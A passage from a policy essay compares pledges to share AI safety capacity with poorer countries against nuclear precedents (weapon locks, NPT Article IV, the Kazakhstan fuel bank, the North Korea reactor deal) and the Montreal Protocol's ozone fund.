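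UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) has suggested the Climate Technology Centre and Network as another model. Each developing country has an office that can request help from the Centre, which finds an organisation in its network to do the work. The country pays nothing. Malawi could use an AI version to ask for help with its Chichewa chatbot test. The centre might send two evaluators from Kenya or India for six weeks, and the ministry would keep the questions, the software and the staff who had learned to use them.

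This arrangement suits safety testing better than a general grant does, because the recipient says what it needs and the centre has to answer a specific request. Anyone could count how many requests the centre accepted and how long each one took. But the climate centre depends heavily on voluntary contributions, and an AI centre with little money would have to turn countries away. An AI centre also could not force a company to give evaluators access to its model.

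### What China and the United States offer

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, reportedly with 29 signatories. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier, when he warned that a few countries and companies might keep AI's benefits to themselves. That warning appeals to the same governments that suspected that safety rules were a way to shut them out.

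A country that joins such an organisation could demand a filter or a training course only if the charter obliged someone to provide it, and a charter normally binds a state only once the state has ratified it.

China's open models may matter more to poorer countries than the organisation does, because an engineer in Malawi can download Alibaba's models today whether or not Malawi joins.

The United States mostly offers AI as an export. In July 2025, President Trump ordered officials to promote packages of American AI technology abroad, including chips, models and cybersecurity measures. A government that buys such a package may get good security tools with it, but because it is a customer, its rights depend on the contract and on American export law. The United States also belongs to the network of government testing institutes, where it has helped lead joint work.

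The United States has been less willing to sign broad declarations. It refused to endorse the February 2025 Paris AI summit statement, which China signed. AP reported that in September 2026 Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and Chinese experts were also expected, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either government there. The newspaper also cites Dwan and Gill's point that neither country backed earlier central safety initiatives. Their warning is fair, though both countries did sign the Bletchley declaration on AI safety in 2023.

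The two governments have also set up an AI hotline between them. It could help prevent a crisis, but a third country would learn of an incident only if one of them chose to share the information.

### Payment for damage and a right to switch off

Small states want more than training and equipment. When asked in Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" for the company's models. According to the account carried by allAfrica, she said the right to stop using a system "has to be a condition of the sale".

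European lawmakers had used the same phrase for Washington's power to cut them off. Mottley wants the customer to have that power over its own systems. Barbados could get much of this through contracts that let the government end a service at once without a penalty and require the supplier to show officials how to disconnect it. The ministry would also need another way to do the work, such as making hospital appointments by hand when the system that runs them is switched off.

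A contract would not stop an outside agent. If an AI agent running in California attacked a bank in Bridgetown, officials could disconnect the bank, but to stop the agent they would need the company, its hosting provider or the American authorities to act.

Getting the company to pay would be harder still. The bank would have to find out whose agent had attacked it, prove that the company was legally responsible, and win a judgment from a court with jurisdiction over it. If a Barbadian court ruled in the bank's favour but the company had no assets in Barbados, the bank might have to start again in an American court.

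Insurance could get money to victims faster. Gill suggests that countries might use insurance schemes for the risks that remain after safety measures. Caribbean governments already share an insurer for hurricanes and earthquakes, which pays out when measurements such as wind speed indicate severe damage, without waiting for a damage assessment. An AI version might pay a bank after, say, 48 hours without service. But the companies would bear the cost only if they paid the premiums, and a bank might rely on the insurance instead of improving its security.

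Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so an AI company could refuse its conditions and lose little revenue. Larger markets have more influence. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a separate 2026 appeal, before they can sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the appeal by then. Caribbean governments could adopt a common purchasing contract, or copy conditions a larger buyer has already won.

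Guterres said in Bridgetown that "safety must travel with the technology." Taken literally, this would put a duty on whoever sells a system. A company that sold a health chatbot in Malawi would have to test it in Chichewa first and give the ministry the results.

### Trying to enforce a pledge

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to publish documents on how they would handle severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The pledge was worded precisely enough that anyone could check whether a company had published its document, and some companies missed the deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that a civil society group released a tracker after the deadline. However, the pledge did not commit the companies to sharing tools with other countries.

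| Pledge | Who made or backed it | What it offers on safety capacity | What someone must do by a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 developers | Testing and protection of the companies' own models | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN General Assembly | A scientific panel, a dialogue and financing options | Deliver a financing report, with no duty to fund it |
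| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Governments at the summit | A voluntary collection of testing tools | Nothing |
| Bridgetown Call, 2026 | The UN and Barbados, with other endorsers unclear | More investment in the Global South | No duty to pay, although Guterres wants a risk framework within a year |

If Malawi had received no training, computing power or money by the end of 2027, it would have nobody to complain against, because no state or company has promised it any of these. The texts do not specify how many testers a country should have or who should pay for them. Gill hopes the framework will indicate what evaluation capacity countries need, which would at least give Malawi a standard to cite.

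Malawi would know that it had received nothing, but it would have more trouble checking a donor's claim to have helped, since a government can describe an existing computer science scholarship as support for AI safety. A public list of each grant's recipient and purpose would make such relabeling easier to spot.

The only remedy for a broken pledge is public criticism at the next meeting. This may embarrass Norway or France, which have asked other governments to take AI risks seriously, but is less likely to affect an American administration that rejects the premise. The pledges impose no duty for domestic law to override, but domestic law could still block help that a government wanted to give. For example, a parliament might refuse to approve the money, or an export control might delay the chips for a regional computing pool.

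Some pledges state explicitly that they create no new obligations. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the 2026 UN climate conference (COP31), covers the use of AI in climate policy, including poorer countries' access to computing power and skills. Its signatories affirm that its aims "create no new obligations". This wording probably makes signing easier, but it also means that recipients can't count on the pledge when they budget.

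### Whether voluntary pledges lead to firmer ones

Supporters of voluntary pledges can point to the speed of the Bridgetown summit. A treaty might have taken years, and the models would have changed several times by then. Voluntary talks can also include countries that earlier meetings left out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. A country that is still working out its needs may be better off with a text that is easy to revise.

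Governments sometimes follow a weak declaration with real work. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up safety institutes since the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The summit gave them a reason to move quickly and an opportunity to coordinate, but it may not have been the cause, because some of these governments already wanted institutes.

Voluntary rules can also become law. In 1989, UN agencies introduced a voluntary system under which exporters of certain dangerous chemicals were supposed to respect an importing country's decision to refuse them. Governments turned this system into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, in 1998, and it took effect in 2004. The precedent is encouraging for Mottley because the treaty gives importing countries a right to refuse shipments. But the move from voluntary system to binding treaty took 15 years,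 and the United States still has not joined.

Critics worry that governments substitute such pledges for action. A minister can sign a declaration and receive good press without asking parliament for money. Each new summit then lets governments announce another aim instead of explaining what happened to the last one. The long wait for the Fund supports this criticism.

A voluntary pledge replaces a firmer one only if the government would otherwise have agreed to the firmer one. The United States would almost certainly not have signed a treaty in Bridgetown that obliged it to share safety tools, so the Call probably did not deprive poorer countries of a binding US commitment. The criticism applies better to governments that say they want stronger action. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. If those 32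 states split the $120 million cost of the testers in low-income countries equally, each would pay $375,000 a year for ten years.

They would not need Washington's or Beijing's consent to do this, and they have several chances to announce it in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, Switzerland holds an AI summit in June, and Britain hosts the G20 in December. Guterres will not be in office to press them, since he leaves at the end of 2026. He has said he will advise his successor to give particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

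## Nuclear technology: weapon locks, reactors and fuel supply

The AI pledges of 2024 to 2026 have no legal force, so they are poor evidence of how well a firmer promise would work. Promises to share nuclear technology have a longer record. A treaty has committed states to sharing civilian nuclear technology since 1970, and in 1994 the United States made a more specific promise, to arrange two reactors for North Korea. American officials have also had to decide whether to help other countries lock their nuclear weapons. They had never promised that help, but safer Soviet or Chinese weapons would have made Americans safer too.

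### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It blocks the signal that arms the weapon until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A terrorist who steals a bomb, or an officer who decides to start a war, still needs a code that only higher command can release.

The United States began installing permissive action links (PALs) in the early 1960s, partly because it kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to use similar locks, because they could help prevent an unauthorised launch that would kill Americans, without making Soviet warheads more powerful. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in broad terms at an arms-control conference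 in Michigan. Soviet engineers later built their own locks, though it is hard to establish how much they owed to the Americans.

China asked for the same help in 1982 and did not get it, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Chinese specialists made the request through Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Agnew took it to Washington, where Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

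Article I of the NPT bars the recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and China had done so in 1964. The ban on assistance therefore didn't cover help to China, and a lock on a Chinese warhead would not have given China control over a weapon it didn't already have. The officials' reason looks weak on the treaty's wording. American secrecy laws on weapon design were a stronger obstacle.

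The Clinton administration also withheld PALs from China in the early 1990s, fearing that China would learn too much about American weapons from them, according to a New York Times report that Lewis (2007) quotes in *No PALs For Paks*. There was a real risk of an accident. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, concluded with his colleagues in 1994 that China relied more on strict procedures than on safe design. Its warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a single accidental detonation in the high explosive from setting off a significant nuclear explosion.

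Hecker visited China's weapons laboratory that October and recommended cooperation on several subjects, including weapon safety. But the State Department limited the first exchanges to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised them. The scientists hoped to build enough trust to discuss weapon safety later. In June 1998 they jointly demonstrated in Beijing a system for guarding nuclear material. Seven months later, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the cooperation collapsed.

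The critics had some evidence. In 1995 an informant had shown the CIA that China held detailed information about an American submarine warhead. China had also tested a step towards more advanced warheads in the same week that it hosted Hecker's team. But the case against the Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected ended with one count of mishandling restricted information and an apology from the judge. In July 1996 China claimed to have tested explosives that are less likely to go off by accident, so refusing help did not stop it from making its weapons safer, though it may have delayed the improvement.

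Pakistan also received no PALs, but the United States spent almost $100 million over six years helping it secure its weapons, according to a New York Times report relayed in 2007 by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, says the US government appropriated more than $100 million between 2001 and 2007. Both figures can be right, because agencies often spend less than they receive.

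The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors and training in the United States. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also lists intrusion detectors, ID systems and fences. A training centre due to open in 2007 was still unfinished that November.

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many government experts favoured offering PALs, but State Department officials considered the transfer illegal under the NPT and American law. Article I of the NPT is a more serious obstacle here than in China's case, because Pakistan tested its first weapon too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however many warheads it has. Supporters of sharing could reply that a lock doesn't help anyone make a bomb. However, a government that trusts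 its locks may be more willing to keep assembled weapons close to a border, which could make war more dangerous.

Pakistan also feared that an American lock might hide a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable its weapons. Pakistan denied rumours in 2003 that the United States had supplied PALs anyway, and Lewis treats the Times report as settling the question. Pakistan kept critical details of its arsenal secret, and Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) describes a debate over whether this secrecy had undercut the whole programme. The US Congressional Research Service also lists low transparency and a lack of incentives among the obstacles to such aid for India and Pakistan.

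### Why some safety devices are easier to share

An American engineer can supply a fence without knowing what is behind it, but needs to know much more about a warhead to fit it with a modern lock. This difference is central to *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia.

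Ding argues that simple safety technologies can spread as ideas. McNaughton could explain the principle of the early PAL in a speech and leave the design to Soviet engineers. Complex devices are built into the weapon, and much of the knowledge needed to install them is unwritten and held by experienced engineers. The two sides therefore have to work together, and each risks revealing how its weapons are built. Ding concludes that states share such technology only when their experts have built up trust. American and Russian laboratories did this in the 1990s, with money and political support from a large American programme to secure the former Soviet arsenal.

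Ding's explanation fits the help Pakistan received, which was mostly equipment for guarding buildings and vehicles. But he studies only four relationships, all with the United States as supplier, and complexity and trust were not the only differences between them. For example, American officials shared the idea of the PAL with the Soviet Union before the NPT existed, but by the time they debated helping Pakistan, lawyers could cite Article I of the treaty as an objection.

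China is a difficult case for Hecker's argument. By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years, and Hecker describes his Chinese hosts as candid and keen to cooperate. Officials who feared espionage narrowed the programme, and Congress and the press then made it politically impossible to continue. Trust between experts may be necessary for complex transfers, but it was not enough to sustain this programme.

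That contact has still not recovered. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that rivalry has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, ten years after the two governments opened a joint training centre outside Beijing (NTI, 2026). Experts met there unofficially in July 2026.

### A treaty right with no named supplier

Article IV of the NPT also recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Its second paragraph commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Parties "in a position to do so" must cooperate in developing nuclear energy, with consideration for poorer regions.

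The article names no supplier, technology, price or date. Suppose Ghana asks the United States, France and South Korea for a reactor on terms it can afford, and all three refuse. Each could say that another country is better placed to help, or that it has already shared as much as possible. Ghana could not show that any of the three had broken the treaty.

Exporters added conditions after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on lists of sensitive goods and rules for selling them. Since 1992 it has required customers other than the five recognised nuclear powers to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. Its members are especially reluctant to sell plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel,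 because both can produce bomb material. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences, so a government could refuse to license a sale to Ghana even if Ghana met all its NPT duties.

American agreements go further. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, an official's account, explains that American law requires a ban on enriching, reprocessing or passing on US-supplied material without Washington's consent. The State Department also asks customers to promise to buy fuel on the market instead of making their own. New Paradigms Forum's *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy*, another official text, describes American help for partners seeking to improve their export controls. A buyer that Washington refuses may therefore meet similar rules elsewhere.

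The exporters' defence is reasonable, because Article IV of the NPT protects only activities that comply with the treaty's bans on spreading nuclear weapons, and an enrichment plant in the wrong hands could defeat the treaty's purpose. Many developing countries object that the exporters wrote the rules among themselves and then made exceptions. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India, which had never joined the NPT, from the requirement to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. The suppliers evidently gave more weight to India's importance as a partner and a market than to its position outside the treaty.

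The NPT's enforcement system covers only one side of the exchange. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian programmes aren't making weapons. The agency's board can refer a suspected violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The board referred Iran after an opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. No inspector checks whether the United States or France has shared nuclear technology as fully as possible, and the Council could hardly punish either of them, since both have a veto.

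A disappointed state can complain at the NPT's review conference, normally held every five years. In 2026 the treaty's 191 parties failed to agree on a final text despite four drafts from the conference president, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that this was the third failure in a row and that Iran's nuclear programme was one of the disputed issues. A successful conference could have criticised a supplier but not ordered it to deliver a reactor. The complaining state could also leave the NPT, but exporters would then have even less reason to sell to it.

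### A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

A country that gets a reactor still needs fuel, and few countries can enrich uranium. In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion towards an enrichment plant and expected a share of its output. After the 1979 revolution the two governments fell out, and Iran never received the uranium. It later cited this experience as a reason to enrich its own.

NTI proposed an international fuel bank in 2006, backed by $50 million from investor Warren Buffett. NTI's co-chairman, former senator Sam Nunn, argued that the bank would give countries an alternative to enriching uranium themselves, according to The Astana Times. The IAEA's board approved the idea in December 2010. The IAEA reports that donors have given $150 million in total, enough to set up the bank and run it for at least ten years. The other donors were the United States, the European Union, the United Arab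 Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan, which also hosts the bank.

The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA estimates that this could power a large city for three years. That is about how long it would run one large reactor, so a country with six would use up the stock in six months.

A state can buy the bank's uranium only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel from the market, another government or any other source. It must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities, have no compliance questions open before the IAEA's board, and pay in advance. These conditions make it harder for a weapons programme to use the bank, but they also exclude some of the countries most likely to lose their suppliers. Iran, for example, could not have qualified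 while the board was examining its record.

Getting the uranium to a reactor is also difficult. The agency keeps the 60 cylinders ready to ship, but Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA needed an agreement with Russia to move uranium across Russian territory. The buyer then has to find a company that can turn the uranium into fuel assemblies for its reactor. Ukraine was able to stop using Russian fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors after Russia's 2022 invasion because the American company Westinghouse had already learned to make assemblies that fit them. A stock of uranium not yet made into assemblies would not have replaced the Russian fuel.

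The bank began operating in December 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites a statement from the host plant that no country had yet asked for the uranium. The bank may still be useful, because a supplier gains less from threatening a customer that can draw on a reserve. But nobody yet knows how quickly the IAEA would release the uranium, or whether a state with powerful enemies would get any.

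The bank is still a much firmer access commitment than Article IV. A single agency controls a known quantity of uranium under published conditions, and an applicant would know at once if it were turned down. But the applicant could not appeal to an outside court, only to the agency's board, where Wasil and colleagues count 13 of 35 seats reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology. An American export ban could not block access to uranium already in Kazakhstan, but Russia could obstruct its transit.

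### The reactors promised to North Korea

In the early 1990s, inspectors suspected that North Korea had hidden some of its plutonium, and North Korea threatened to leave the NPT. Under the Agreed Framework, which it signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. North Korea would also get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

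Any reactor of this type produces some plutonium, but its operators have to shut it down to remove the fuel, which inspectors would notice. North Korea would also have had to import the enriched uranium, so the reactors would have made it more dependent on foreign suppliers than its own plants did.

The United States left most of the cost to its allies. It founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan, and the European Union joined later. The reactors were expected to cost $4.6 billion, of which South Korea agreed to pay 70% and Japan about $1 billion. North Korea would repay the cost over 20 years without interest. The United States paid mainly for oil, which cost roughly $400 million over the life of the agreement.

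| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1994 | The United States and North Korea sign the Agreed Framework |
| December 1995 | KEDO and North Korea agree on the terms of supply |
| August 1997 | Workers begin preparing the site |
| August 2002 | Workers pour the first concrete for a reactor |
| October 2002 | The United States accuses North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment |
| November 2002 | KEDO decides to stop the oil deliveries |
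| January 2003 | North Korea announces that it is leaving the NPT |
| December 2003 | KEDO suspends construction |
| May 2006 | KEDO ends the project, with about a third of the work done |
| October 2006 | North Korea tests its first nuclear weapon |

Both sides caused delays. North Korea first objected to reactors of South Korean design. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground in the South with armed infiltrators on board, and in 1998 it fired a rocket over Japan. Both incidents interrupted cooperation from North Korea's neighbours. KEDO's members took years to agree on how to share the cost, and the US Congress was often reluctant to fund the oil. By the time workers poured the first concrete, it was too late for the reactors to be ready in 2003.

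The American government blamed North Korea for the collapse. The Agreed Framework obliged North Korea to keep working to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which it had renounced uranium enrichment plants. Enriched uranium offered a second route to a bomb. American officials said North Korean diplomats admitted to an enrichment programme when challenged in October 2002.

North Korea denied making that admission and accused Washington of breaking the bargain first. The reactors were years behind schedule, oil had often arrived late, and the United States had kept many of its sanctions although both governments had agreed to move towards normal relations. The Framework also provided for a formal American assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Instead, President George W. Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002.

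The United States was probably right to suspect that North Korea had a uranium enrichment programme. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges, although it is uncertain how far the work had got by 2002. Enrichment was a clearer breach than the delay in building the reactors, because 2003 was only a target date for them. But the plutonium freeze had held for eight years and ended soon after KEDO stopped the oil, so the American response to the suspected enrichment helped to reopen the plutonium route to a bomb.

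The Agreed Framework described the reactors precisely, but it committed the United States only to "undertake to make arrangements" for the project, which is closer to an obligation of conduct than of result. President Clinton added a letter promising to use the full powers of his office to provide the reactors if the project failed through no fault of North Korea's, subject to the approval of Congress. KEDO took on the duty to supply the reactors, but it could spend only what its members gave it.

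North Korea could easily see that construction was late because the site was on its own coast. The Americans had more trouble detecting enrichment because inspectors were watching the frozen plutonium plants, not the whole country.

No court could make both governments keep their commitments, so each side's main remedy was to stop keeping its own. KEDO cut off the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. These actions hurt the other side but also destroyed the arrangement. Both sides later demanded compensation for the abandoned project, but neither received it.

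American law could have stopped the project even without the dispute over enrichment. If the reactors had contained major American nuclear components, the United States would have needed a nuclear cooperation agreement with North Korea, which Congress could have blocked. Clinton also had no way to bind his successor, who distrusted the deal.

### Where the comparison fits AI

The history of the PAL is the closest parallel to sharing AI safety tools. A test format or a written policy for a filter is a simple technology in Ding's sense, and a supplier can publish it without knowing who will use it. Protecting model weights is more like fitting a lock to a warhead, because engineers may need to inspect the recipient's servers and reveal some of their own methods. That work depends on trust that takes years to build.

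The Cox Report shows the risk of putting all cooperation into one programme. If American and Indian engineers exchanged incident reports and secured model weights under the same agreement, a spying scandal over the weights could also end the exchange of reports. Separate agreements would give the exchange of reports, which is simpler work, a better chance of surviving.

Pakistan's fear of a kill switch resembles the worry about backdoors in foreign AI tools. An AI supplier can ease that worry by letting the recipient's engineers read the code and build the program themselves. Offering similar access to a permissive action link (PAL) is much harder because its design may be secret.

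Some proposals would model an AI treaty on the NPT. If such a treaty followed Article IV and offered poorer states "the fullest possible" access to safety tools in return for inspections, inspectors could report a poorer state's violations, but that state would have trouble proving that a supplier had broken the agreement.

The comparison is less reliable where nuclear supply depends on physical material. A reactor uses up its uranium, so a fuel bank holds a limited stock and needs guards and strict rules about who may draw on it. A safeguard filter is easy to copy, so its owner can give one to every health ministry in advance, and no ministry has to prove that it has run out of other options. But unlike uranium, which stays usable in storage for years, a filter needs regular updates, so a useful reserve of AI tools would need its own engineers.

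A cut-off also takes effect much faster in AI than in nuclear fuel supply. A nuclear power station typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives its owner time to find another supplier or apply to the fuel bank. When the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the service stopped the same evening. A bank that took a month to review each application might be fast enough for a reactor, but it would be too slow for a hospital under attack.

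Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers, so they have some chance of noticing if a customer diverts it. They have no similar way to count hidden copies of an AI model. This makes it harder to enforce conditions on the recipient of a model that finds software flaws, though it hardly matters for a harmless filter.

Computing chips are a closer analogy to nuclear material because suppliers can count them, delay deliveries and refuse replacements. A regional computing pool in Africa could keep spare processors for its members, as the IAEA keeps a uranium reserve for its member states.

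Partial delivery is also worth more with AI tools than with reactors. KEDO spent about $1.5 billion and completed a third of a reactor project, but North Korea got no electricity from it. If a supplier gave Malawi's health ministry a filter and its weights in March but cancelled the training planned for June, the ministry could still use the filter. A recipient that distrusts its supplier would do well to ask first for the parts that work on their own.

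## The ozone fund and the TRIPS duty to encourage technology transfer

In the nuclear agreements, the countries that promised to share technology mostly decided for themselves how much to give. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, leaves its rich members less freedom. Since 1990 it has obliged them to pay the extra costs that developing countries face in complying. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, obliges developed members to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the poorest countries. Those members have to report on this every year, but there is no fund to pay for the transfers. Developing countries have gained far more from the Montreal Protocol than from this TRIPS duty.

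### What developing countries agreed to

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987, only 24 countries, most of them rich, signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, according to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*. China and India stayed out, even though developing countries were allowed ten extra years to comply. They used few CFCs per person, but hundreds of millions of their people would soon be buying refrigerators. This gave them bargaining power, because the added CFCs could have cancelled out much of the rich countries' cuts.

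Governments met in London in June 1990 to amend the treaty. A draft from that month, the United Nations' *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), sets out both a duty to transfer technology and new terms for developing countries, so negotiators were treating the two as one bargain. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

Under paragraph 5 of *Article 5* in the Ozone Secretariat's text, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises of funding and technology. A rich country that withholds this help therefore has a weaker case for complaining when those countries exceed the limits.

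Paragraph 6 gives developing countries a way to use this. Suppose Bangladesh has done all it practicably can but will miss a limit because the money for its factories did not arrive. It can notify the Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, in writing. The Secretariat passes the notice to the other members, who decide at their next meeting what to do. Until then, nobody can start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against Bangladesh.

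The notice doesn't cancel the limit or force anyone to pay. If the members can't agree on a response, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Either group can therefore block a decision it opposes, such as one that blames donors or one that ignores the complaint. The pressure on donors comes mostly from their own interest in the ozone layer, since CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released.

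The duty to transfer technology is weaker. *Article 10A*, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, requires each member to take "every practicable step" to get the best substitutes to developing countries quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions". This is an obligation of conduct, so a government could meet it even if no company agreed to license its technology.

### How the Fund decides and pays

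The promise of money is firmer. *Article 10*, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, set up the Multilateral Fund, which "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning costs that a country has only because of the treaty. Richer members contribute according to the UN's scale for dividing its own budget. Their contributions must be additional to other aid, so a donor isn't supposed to count a scholarship it was already paying for.

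The word "agreed" matters because donors and recipients share control of the Fund. A committee of seven developing countries and seven donors manages it, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*. If all 14 members vote, ten votes meet the two-thirds requirement, but seven donors and three developing countries could not pass a rule together because at least four developing countries must support it. Neither group can therefore make the spending rules stingier or more generous without support from the other.

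The full membership also prefers to decide by consensus. When two Eastern European countries competed for one seat on the committee that examines non-compliance, the Ozone Secretariat warned that a vote would be the first in the Protocol's 40 years.

Members set the Fund's budget every three years. In Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Only $360 million is new, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier years. The total is 28% below the record $965 million for 2024 to 2026 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

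The package also covers only 41% to 57% of the estimated need, which the treaty's expert panel had put at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The Secretariat nevertheless calls the support adequate. That may be true for a while, since a fund with $335 million unspent was probably not short of cash. But the panel expects developing countries to need another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030 to 2032, and the unspent money will be gone by then.

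A developing country would have trouble showing that the low total breaks the treaty, because Article 10 lets the members set the budget and they set this one together. The Fund's promise is therefore quite reliable for a project it has approved, but less reliable for a country still waiting for approval.

### Converting a refrigerator factory

Walton, a Bangladeshi manufacturer, used a gas called HCFC-141b to make the insulating foam in its refrigerators. HCFCs damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. Between 2011 and 2014 Walton replaced 183.7 tonnes of the gas with cyclopentane, according to the Green Cooling Initiative. The Multilateral Fund approved a grant of about $1.15 million for the conversion, or $6.24 per kilogram of HCFC-141b.

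The Fund works out such a grant in two parts:

grant = extra capital cost + (extra running cost per year × years of transition)

Cyclopentane catches fire easily, so a factory needs ventilation and gas alarms as well as new foaming machines. The foam may also insulate less well, and the Transparency Partnership notes that manufacturers may have to make it thicker, which uses more material in every refrigerator. The table applies the formula to an imaginary factory about the size of Walton's, which uses 180 tonnes of HCFC-141b a year.

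| Item | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|
| New tanks, foaming machines, ventilation and alarms | $1,050,000 |
| Minus a replacement machine the factory would have bought anyway | −$150,000 |
| Retraining and safety tests | $50,000 |
| Extra running costs for one year, at $1 per kilogram of old gas | $180,000 |
| **Grant** | **$1,130,000, or $6.28 per kilogram** |

The second row makes the cost "incremental". If the factory was about to replace a machine anyway, the treaty didn't cause that expense, and the Fund won't pay it. The owner has a reason to exaggerate how long the old machines would have lasted, so someone who knows the industry has to check.

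The Fund pays extra running costs only for a limited transition period, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In the example, the running costs would come to $1.8 million over ten years. The Fund would pay $180,000 of that, and the owner or its customers would have to pay the rest. GRID-Arendal likewise reports that the Fund, businesses and consumers share the cost of giving up these chemicals.

Judging projects by their cost per kilogram also favours large factories. A workshop that uses two tonnes a year might still need $60,000 of ventilation and alarms, which is $30 per kilogram. The consultants COWI evaluated the Fund in 1995 and found that it had favoured larger companies in this way. The Fund later began adjusting its rules to help smaller companies.

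The Multilateral Fund pays for machines, national ozone offices, and training for technicians and customs officers. GRID-Arendal describes regional networks in which 90 of these offices were already exchanging information, and says the offices were critical to the phase-out. They gave each government a few people whose job was to carry out the treaty. Most of the African AI testing projects described earlier have lacked this kind of funding.

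### Results and how far to trust them

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is recovering. IGSD, a research institute that specialises in fast climate measures, credits projects backed by the Fund with eliminating about 459,000 tonnes of these substances by the end of 2014, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone (IGSD, 2014).

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the Fund. Members also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, and chemical companies developed substitutes that they were eager to sell. No comparable group of developing countries faced the same limits without the money. But China and India joined only after the other members had agreed to the Fund, which suggests it at least helped bring them in.

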